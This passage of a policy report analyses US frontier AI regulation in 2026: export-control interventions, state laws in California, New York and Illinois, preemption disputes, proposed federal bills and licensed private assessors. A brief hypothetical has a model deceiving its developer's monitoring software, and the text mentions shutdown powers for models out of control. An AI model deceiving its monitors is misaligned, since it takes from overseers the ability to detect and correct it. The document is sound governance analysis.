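Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, wants to replace these improvised decisions with a formal system. According to Huxiu, his plan would build federal requirements on the safety frameworks that companies already have. Independent auditors certified by the government would check that companies follow them. A company that passed would get some protection from lawsuits and become eligible for government contracts.

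This would supply most of what the 2026 process lacks. Developers would know the requirements in advance, and an official who disliked a company could not quietly hold up its model. But unless the law also barred companies that failed the audit from releasing their models, a developer that could do without the rewards for passing, such as government contracts and legal protection, might release its model anyway. The security officials who intervened in June would probably also want to keep some emergency power.

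The administration next adopted the idea of outside auditors, but without a law requiring them. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a White House accord on safety. The companies agreed to track their models' capabilities with strong internal controls, hire independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls. Trump called the accord morally binding and stressed self-regulation.

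At a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the oversight committee was due to meet by 31 January 2027 and would assess whether companies were keeping to the accord. The reported terms give it no power to fine a company or stop a release. An unfavourable finding could still embarrass a company, or alert an official who has legal powers. In that case the accord would rely on the same threat as the voluntary framework.

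### Other powers the government could use

Export control is one of several existing powers that might support licensing. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before the events of 2026, surveyed these powers and concluded that they could not provide a complete licensing system without new legislation, though some could provide parts of one.

| Power | Possible use | Main obstacle |
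|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Make one company apply for a licence for certain transactions | Remote use of a model may not be an export |
| Published export control | Apply the same rule to every model above a technical threshold | The same doubt about remote use |
| Defense Production Act: information | Make developers report on training, security and tests | No power to refuse |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Reserve scarce chips for developers that meet set conditions | Unused since the Cold War |
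| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings that involve foreigners | Exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |

The allocation power comes closest to a licence, because a developer that failed the conditions could not get the chips. The memorandum describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely use of the law. In 2019 Congress renewed the Defense Production Act only until September 2025, so any use in 2026 would also depend on a later renewal. The government could also attach conditions to federal funding, but they would not bind a company that didn't want the money.

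Export rules generally do not cover software that anyone may download and pass on, so a developer that published its model's parameters might escape the controls that stopped Fable.

### If a court or a new president took it away

Hoover's informal rationing of radio wavelengths collapsed after a court, and then the government's own lawyer, said stations did not have to obey. The 2026 arrangement could fail in a similar way, but the result would depend on the court's ruling.

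If a judge ruled only that Lutnick had skipped a required procedure, Commerce could follow the procedure and impose the controls again. If the judge ruled instead that remote use is not an export, Commerce would lose its main means of stopping foreigners from using a model on an American server, though it could probably still stop a company from sending the model's parameters abroad. Congress could restore the lost power by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Until then, the White House could still ask developers to wait, but they would have less reason to agree.

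Developers may be slow to bring such a case. Anthropic complied in June, and a customer sued instead. A frontier developer depends on the government for contracts and goodwill over its next release, so it might reasonably prefer a few weeks' delay to a long lawsuit. Zenith, which had at most two hours of airtime a week to lose, broke the terms of its licence and fought the prosecution that followed. A developer whose model the government blocked indefinitely would also have little reason to keep obeying.

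A new president could revoke the June order with a signature and without a court, and developers could not insist that the reviews continue. The next administration could also keep the framework and apply it more harshly, since outsiders could not compare the new criteria with the old ones.

If the threat disappeared, developers could continue the reviews voluntarily, and Anthropic has promised to do so for its most advanced models. But a developer that released its model at once could take customers from those still waiting for the government's tests, and those developers might then stop waiting, even if all of them would have preferred a common delay. An agreement among the companies could prevent this but might break antitrust law. According to the memorandum, a president can approve voluntary industry agreements under the Defense Production Act and give their members a defence against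 antitrust suits. Such an agreement could hold its members to a common delay but could not force other developers to join.

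## Several regulators in one country, and proposals for a single one

While the White House relied on requests and export controls, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that regulate frontier developers directly. From January 2027, a company that operates in all three states will answer to three sets of officials, none of whom can refuse it permission to train or release a model.

### What three states ask of one developer

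California's SB 53 was the first of three state laws on frontier AI safety. New York's RAISE Act took its final form in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. All three share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
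| Registration | None | By 1 January 2027, renewed at least every two years | None listed |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours, plus an alert within 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate maximum for repeat violations |
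| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Suppose that Alder, the imagined laboratory, has grown into a large frontier developer with customers in New York, Illinois and California. In March 2027 its engineers conclude that a model has been deceiving the company's monitoring software in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Alder has 72 hours to tell New York's new oversight office. It also has 72 hours in Illinois, where the report goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). It has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. Alder will probably write one report within 72 hours and send it to all of these offices.

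The safety documents overlap even more. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical versions of both. Illinois barred its cities and counties from regulating AI, which removed a possible fourth layer of rules.

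*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an emerging patchwork. But so far the three laws mostly duplicate each other, and a developer can obey all three at once. That would be much harder if the states issued licences. Alder would need three approvals to sell one model in all three states, and if it trained its models in California, a refusal there could stop its research as well as its sales.

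The present laws do not require a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a model. Alder must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model, but it does not have to leave time for anyone to review the report first. New York's attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking the safety framework it wrote for itself. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but does not set a level of safety, so a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less.

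### What New York can do to a company that fails to register

New York comes closest to requiring a licence. The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This bar resembles a licensing law, but the Act creates a registration requirement because it gives the regulator no ground for refusing a complete statement.

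New York's regulator is a new office called DIGIT, inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If a company does not file, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing and collect the unpaid share of costs. A full year's fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company required to file.

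New York's attorney general can ask a court for larger penalties. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations that carry a penalty of $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. These amounts are small for a frontier developer. The Act does not give DIGIT power to switch off an unregistered company's models. The attorney general can generally ask a judge to stop a business that persistently breaks the law, and the Act preserves existing remedies, so an injunction may be possible. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson would not explain how New York planned to act against companies that don't register.

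Most companies will probably register anyway, because refusing gains them little. They would still owe the money, and everyone already knows who they are. Refusing would mainly keep their owners' identities private, since registration requires a privately held developer to name everyone who has held 5 per cent or more of it in the past five years.

DIGIT must also publish a list of the companies that have filed. Customers could use it like the registry Hadfield helped propose, but the Act neither requires them to check it nor forbids them to buy from unlisted companies.

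DIGIT has had little time to prepare. Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although other department staff were already working on the law. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

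### State powers to stop a model

New York and California are both considering stronger powers. Hochul has been studying "kill switches", emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published a more detailed proposal for California on 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, it would let state officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect before any judge reviewed it, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order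 once the danger had passed. The legislature would have to create this power, which California does not have now.

Under an emergency power, unlike a licence, a developer can proceed until a government intervenes. But if several governments held such a power, the result could be much the same as requiring approval from all of them. Suppose California, New York and the federal government could each halt a model, and each would wrongly halt a given safe model 2 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful halt would be about 6 per cent. The advantage is that a dangerous model would have to escape the notice of all three. But if all three halted a model, the developer would need each of them to lift its order, and each might demand a different repair.

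### Federal attempts to displace state law

Federal officials have been trying to remove state AI laws for more than a year. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

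The order directs federal officials but does not bind the states. Federal law normally preempts, or displaces, state law only through a statute or an agency rule made under one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement instead, voting on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on it. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. EPIC seems to have the stronger argument on the frontier laws, because no federal statute yet regulates catastrophic risks from AI models, so it is hard to say what those state laws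 would conflict with.

Federal pressure has had some effect even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its Act with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier law much like California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which passed a House committee without dissent but died in the senate. But New York and Illinois went ahead, so states can evidently resist.

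A statute could end the dispute. A House discussion draft in June 2026 would have frozen state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor into a "federal ceiling". States can set stricter rules than a federal floor requires, but a ceiling would prevent that.

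The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, independent audits and verification, and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this section. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children.

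In return, large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, publish frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements and undergo annual audits. The very largest would also have to hire licensed private assessors. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Commerce could not refuse to register a developer, but it could order a company to stop developing, deploying or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

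An emergency shutdown does not obviously belong to any of the three areas the ceiling covers in section 9(b), so California might have been able to create its proposed power even under the July version. A court could still find that a state's shutdown order conflicted with a Commerce decision to leave the model running.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that makes section 9(b) a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal Act would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. She has not released the full text, and much depends on how courts would compare state and federal law. New York requires quick incident reports but no audits. If judges compared the laws duty by duty, its 72-hour deadline would survive alongside any slower federal one. If they compared the laws as a whole, they might decide that a federal Act with compulsory audits was more protective, and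 New York's law, including the deadline, would be preempted.

New York already has a simpler way to avoid duplication. DIGIT can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that follows the federal rule then complies with New York's, provided it sends the state a copy of each report. The state decides whether the rules are equivalent and must withdraw the designation if they no longer are.

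### The cost argument and the states' reply

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

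This estimate is weak evidence against the frontier laws because it covers state AI laws of every kind and predates the final RAISE Act and SB 315. Their heaviest duties fall on a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which have to publish documents and report accidents. It's hard to see how this could slow AI adoption enough to reduce tax revenue by hundreds of billions of dollars.

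Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, made a better argument at a debate on 1 December 2026, which Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said that states can define the same product differently and impose conflicting duties, such as making a service verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. This is most expensive for small businesses, he argued, and some may leave certain states altogether. His example came from online safety law, where the conflict is real. The three frontier laws largely share their definitions and cover few small businesses, though both could change as more states legislate.

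The states reply that Congress has provided nothing to replace their laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze because they feared that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would, however, leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and frontier laws address those risks. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and that courts could then resolve any direct conflicts.

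Even for those who want federal rules, the gap between the old law and the new is a practical problem. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its most important regulations, and agencies often miss such deadlines. According to a statement published by Capitol Releases, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Keeping the state laws that long seems a small burden if it avoids a period without any enforcement.

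### Three designs for central power

Preemption removes competing regulators, but it does not by itself give the remaining one the power to refuse a license. Three other federal proposals differ a good deal on whether to grant that power.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that a Department of Artificial Intelligence would license laboratories and authorise advanced development. Its secretary alone would set and update the threshold for what needs a permit. This is full licensing, although Sanders and Casar's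 own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes "model review processes" and does not mention permits.

The penalties are much harsher than the states'. An individual could face up to 20 years in prison and a ten-year ban from the industry, while a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving it. These penalties could deter even a developer with no customers or suppliers to lose, provided the government can catch the people responsible.

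The secretary would have the final word inside the executive branch, subject to the president's power to dismiss cabinet secretaries. A laboratory that lost its case could presumably sue under ordinary administrative law, but neither account describes an appeal. The accounts also don't mention displacing state laws, so a company with a federal permit might still have to register in New York. The department would have no direct authority over foreign laboratories, so the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls.

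Under the bill, nobody could start until the rules were ready, which is the reverse of what happened in Italian broadcasting. This prevents a company from growing too powerful to be refused a license, but any delay in setting up the agency would delay the whole industry. The Federal Radio Commission was slow to acquire the staff it needed, and a new AI department might be too. The department would also have to decide which systems match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some people would say that existing models already do.

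In September 2025, two years after their licensing framework, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the more limited Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced models would have to take part and give the department the information it requested, and could not deploy their models otherwise. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

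This gives the department a lot of power over a company that refuses to cooperate, but much less over one that cooperates and does badly, because the right to deploy depends on taking part in the tests, not on passing them. The Energy Secretary would decide what the programme involved, and the courts could settle whether a company had complied, but Congress would have to decide later what to do about dangerous results. The bill would require testing without preempting state law, so the state duties would continue. Commerce would also keep its claim to restrict models through export controls, so a developer could complete the Energy Department's tests and still receive a letter from Commerce like the one that shut down Fable 5.

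Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

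Under Anthropic's draft, the judge therefore makes the decision, and presumably a higher court could reverse it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would issue the order itself, and the developer could then demand a hearing at which the department had to justify it. This affects whom a delay harms, because the model stays available under Anthropic's draft until Commerce has persuaded a judge, but can go offline first under the FRONTIER Act or California's proposal. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay might be short, but a judge without technical staff may hesitate over classified evidence about a model's abilities.

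Anthropic has an obvious interest in its draft after the June shutdown. The draft would make a repeat much harder, since the fault reported in Fable would probably not meet its threshold. Anthropic's interest does not make the design wrong. Anyone who thinks officials acted carelessly in June has good reason to want a judge involved, but people who believe a cyberattack could spread within minutes will want Commerce to act first.

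The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but it too would leave some authority divided. Outside evaluators would examine the models, the Commerce Department would decide whether to go to court, and a judge would decide whether to stop anything. None of them would approve a model before release.

### Congress in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction and lists no later action. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

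*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next Congress will be very different, with Democrats winning at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The Sanders and Casar bill has attracted more attention since the election, but it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support it.

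These majorities are not large enough to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. President Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a federal floor that preserves stricter state laws is close to the opposite. Democrats would also need some Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. A law that creates a real licensor therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind, either on his own or in response to an accident.

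Authority over AI is also divided inside Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. The states have fewer such obstacles. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia, who will now sit in the Utah senate, plans to reintroduce the bill it rejected.

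## Licensed private assessors in place of a licensing agency

Congress seems unlikely to soon create an agency that licenses AI developers. It could instead license private assessors and let them judge the developers. The government would need enough expertise to pick a few competent assessors, but it would not have to examine every company itself. Supporters of this design think it would work better than a single agency even if Congress were willing to create one.

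### The case against a central agency

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, who later helped propose the registry of AI models, set out the design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Each developer must buy the services of one private regulator, but can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the government sets that standard for all of them.

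In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Clark and Hadfield argue that an agency would fail because legislators and officials lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into good technical rules. Companies that regulate themselves have the knowledge but do not answer to the public. A private regulator could make money by inventing a better way to test models. Clark and Hadfield do not claim that markets for private regulation would work in all circumstances.

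Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on their work but focuses more on politics. He expects many groups besides AI companies to lobby a central regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose work to AI, and any of them might press for rules that make it less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review its answers.

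Ball also doubts that an agency could do the job. Governing AI will probably require using AI, and governments adopt new technology slowly. Congress may not pay for the work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips. Both parties support the controls, but the bureau has outdated computer systems and too little money. Developers also may not share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

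The concern that Congress might underfund a regulator is persuasive, but it also counts against Ball's own plan, which needs a government commission to license and audit the private bodies. The commission would at least need less money than a full regulator, and Ball would deny it broad rule-making powers so that lobbyists had less to gain from it.

Joining Ball's scheme would be voluntary. A developer that met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection is worth much more to a rich company that many people might sue than to a small developer with few assets.

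### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be assessed. Its July text sorts developers into three tiers, and those in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below. LegiScan lists three sponsors from each party.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
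| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Register; publish a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed assessor |

A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending tests to leave the lowest tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion but sold nothing would therefore stay in that tier and would not have to publish a framework or have an auditor. The Commerce Department could not close this gap by regulation, because it could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

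Suppose Alder, the imagined laboratory, has reached the top tier. It publishes a framework that explains how it measures catastrophic risks, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. Alder must follow the framework, and an outside auditor checks once a year whether it does. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence.

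The licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, has the harder job of judging whether Alder's precautions are good enough, including those for models that Alder only uses internally. They are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about that, because the answer depends on how much risk society should accept as well as on test results.

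At least every six months, the assessor sends a report to Alder and Commerce at the same time, so Alder cannot suppress a bad one. Alder then has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the assessor has seven more days to give an opinion on whether those corrections are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder has to send Commerce the opinion and publish the report with sensitive details removed.

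A new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department would license the assessors. Applicants would have to submit their testing methods and show that they are independent of the whole AI industry, not just of their clients. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence of an assessor that lost its independence, relied on obsolete methods or passed models whose safeguards proved inadequate. An assessor could keep its licence if it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

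An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model would normally also cover later models trained largely on that model's answers, and violating the order could cost $10 million a day. Courts could not review a first, provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. In return, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way. Officials might still be able to send a letter like the one that shut down Fable 5 if they gave a different reason for it.

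### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI assessors. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

McNerney's law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency will be able to reject an auditor that lacks expertise or independence, but developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. If somebody sues a developer, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

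The bill was once more ambitious. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. An earlier version might also have shielded certified developers from liability, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Such a shield would have been close to Ball's plan. The similarity is not surprising, since Ball was a fellow at the advocacy group Fathom when he wrote his paper, and the Senate analysis names Fathom as the bill's source.

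The other law controls who may carry out audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or performs an AI audit needed to comply with state law must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not examine their own work or assign staff who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but the law lists no ground for refusing one that files the required information. In 2025 the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

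California will therefore require auditors to register, but the state apparently cannot refuse a registration. It can refuse to grant the separate designation, but auditors can work without it. Even if the legislature combined the two into a proper licence for assessors, California law would still not require frontier developers to hire a licensed assessor.

### Developers who choose a lenient assessor

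Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its assessor and presumably pay it. An assessor with a reputation for strictness could lose clients even if none asked it to lie. The bill bars developers from tying the yearly auditor's fee to the result, and California has the same rule for its designated organisations. These rules do not solve the problem, because a dissatisfied client can still hire somebody else next time.

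The best evidence on licensed private assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must commission a yearly pollution audit from a state-approved private firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They let 240 factories keep choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other technicians repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

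Auditors chosen by the factories reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. The factories they audited then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference was probably due to their incentives rather than their skill or character.

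State approval had not kept Gujarat's auditors honest, which suggests that licensing AI assessors would not be enough either. The experiment is less clear about the remedy, because the researchers made several changes together and the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Measuring smoke a second time is also much easier than establishing how dangerous a model is.

Random assignment would still help. In the earlier example of five licensors, a dangerous developer had a 60 per cent chance of approval from the lenient one and a 10 per cent chance from each of the others. If an official assigned it to one of the five at random, its chance of approval would be 20 per cent.

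Paying assessors from a common fund would make it easier to keep them honest. Suppose an assessor has five clients that each pay it $20 million a year, and one of them will leave if the assessor reports a fault. Reporting the fault would cost the assessor $20 million a year, while hiding it would put the whole $100 million at risk if Commerce found out and revoked its licence. An assessor that cares only about money will report the fault if it thinks the chance of losing its licence is above 20 per cent. If the fees came from a common fund and clients could not leave, reporting the fault would cost it nothing, so even a small chance of losing its licence would be enough to make it report.

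But these reforms remove much of the competition that Clark and Hadfield wanted. Assessors have less reason to develop cheaper or better tests if doing so cannot win them clients. The fund could pay a bonus for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but someone would need to know the correct result to judge accuracy.

Ball would still let developers choose their assessor, but would make a lenient one risky for its clients. If the government revoked a private body's licence for negligence, every developer that body had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients. But there are so few American firms at the frontier that one popular body might certify half of them. Developers would know that officials might hesitate to expose so much of the industry to lawsuits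 at once.

Fathom makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government revoke a licence when an assessor's work fails in practice. This works for accidents that are common enough for officials to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose an assessor is so careless that each of its five clients has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. If the risks are independent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of them causes one in ten years. Commerce therefore could not wait for failures and would have to judge the assessor's work directly.

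Liability could be another check on assessors, since a careless one might have to compensate the victims of a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this check. Victims could sue a licensed assessor only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An assessor that had followed the rules would be protected from liability. One reason for such generous protection is that few firms would want to assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it leaves losing the licence as almost the only penalty for careless work.

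### Too few assessors

If a developer needs an assessor's approval for each release, a shortage of assessors can stop a model as effectively as a refusal. Suppose six developers each want to release four models a year, and four assessors can each examine four models a year. The developers need 24 assessments but get 16, so eight models cannot go on sale that year even though nobody has refused them. The assessors also decide whose model to examine first, perhaps by who pays most, and a developer at the back of the queue has no decision to appeal.

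The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this because assessors would examine the company's precautions continuously instead of approving each model. Developers would also have to hire an assessor only after Commerce had licensed one with room for a client, and they would then have a year to comply. A shortage of assessors at the start would therefore exempt the largest developers instead of blocking them, and if no suitable assessor ever applied, they would never have to undergo an assessment.

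The risk is greater after that. A single assessor with room for one client would be enough to start the one-year deadline for every developer in the top tier. A developer that could not find an assessor by then could keep releasing models but could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The maximum for a full year would be $365 million, more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies. The bill has no explicit exception for a developer that tries and fails to hire an assessor, but a judge could presumably impose a smaller fine.

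It is hard to increase the supply of assessors without making them less independent, because many of the people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. Ball suggests requiring assessors' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry. Such rules exclude some qualified people. The FRONTIER Act would let an assessor subcontract specialised work, which should help a little. It would also require GAO, the congressional auditor, to report every year on how many assessors there are and whether they can meet demand.

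### An assessor who cannot stop a release

A developer can ignore an assessor that does its job well. Under Ball's plan, the assessor could withdraw a developer's certificate, but the developer would lose only its legal protection. A developer can also release a model after an unfavourable report from a Californian assessor.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to stop at once, but does not have to act on the referral.

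The bill has a gap when a developer's precautions are inadequate but the danger is not yet imminent. Suppose Alder's assessor concludes that the company's safeguards would probably fail against a skilled terrorist, but sees no sign that anyone is about to try. The risks outweigh the benefits, so Alder's precautions fall short of the bill's standard. Alder has to reply to the report and publish it, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow the recommendations. If the Secretary decides the danger is not yet imminent, Alder can release the model. Commerce has to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap, but that phrase appears in a list of rules about assessors and may not apply to developers.

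One solution would be to delay a release automatically for a couple of weeks after an unfavourable opinion, so that the default was caution while Commerce decided what to do. But a private company could hold up a rival's most valuable product, at least briefly, and American courts have been wary of letting private bodies use government power without official supervision. The delay would therefore have to be short, and Commerce would need the power to end it early.

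### The central power that remains

Private assessors could do much of the work of examining developers, but a central authority would still be needed. The White House accord, under which AI companies agreed to hire auditors, has no such authority, so companies can choose any auditor they like and no official can disqualify one for being too lenient.

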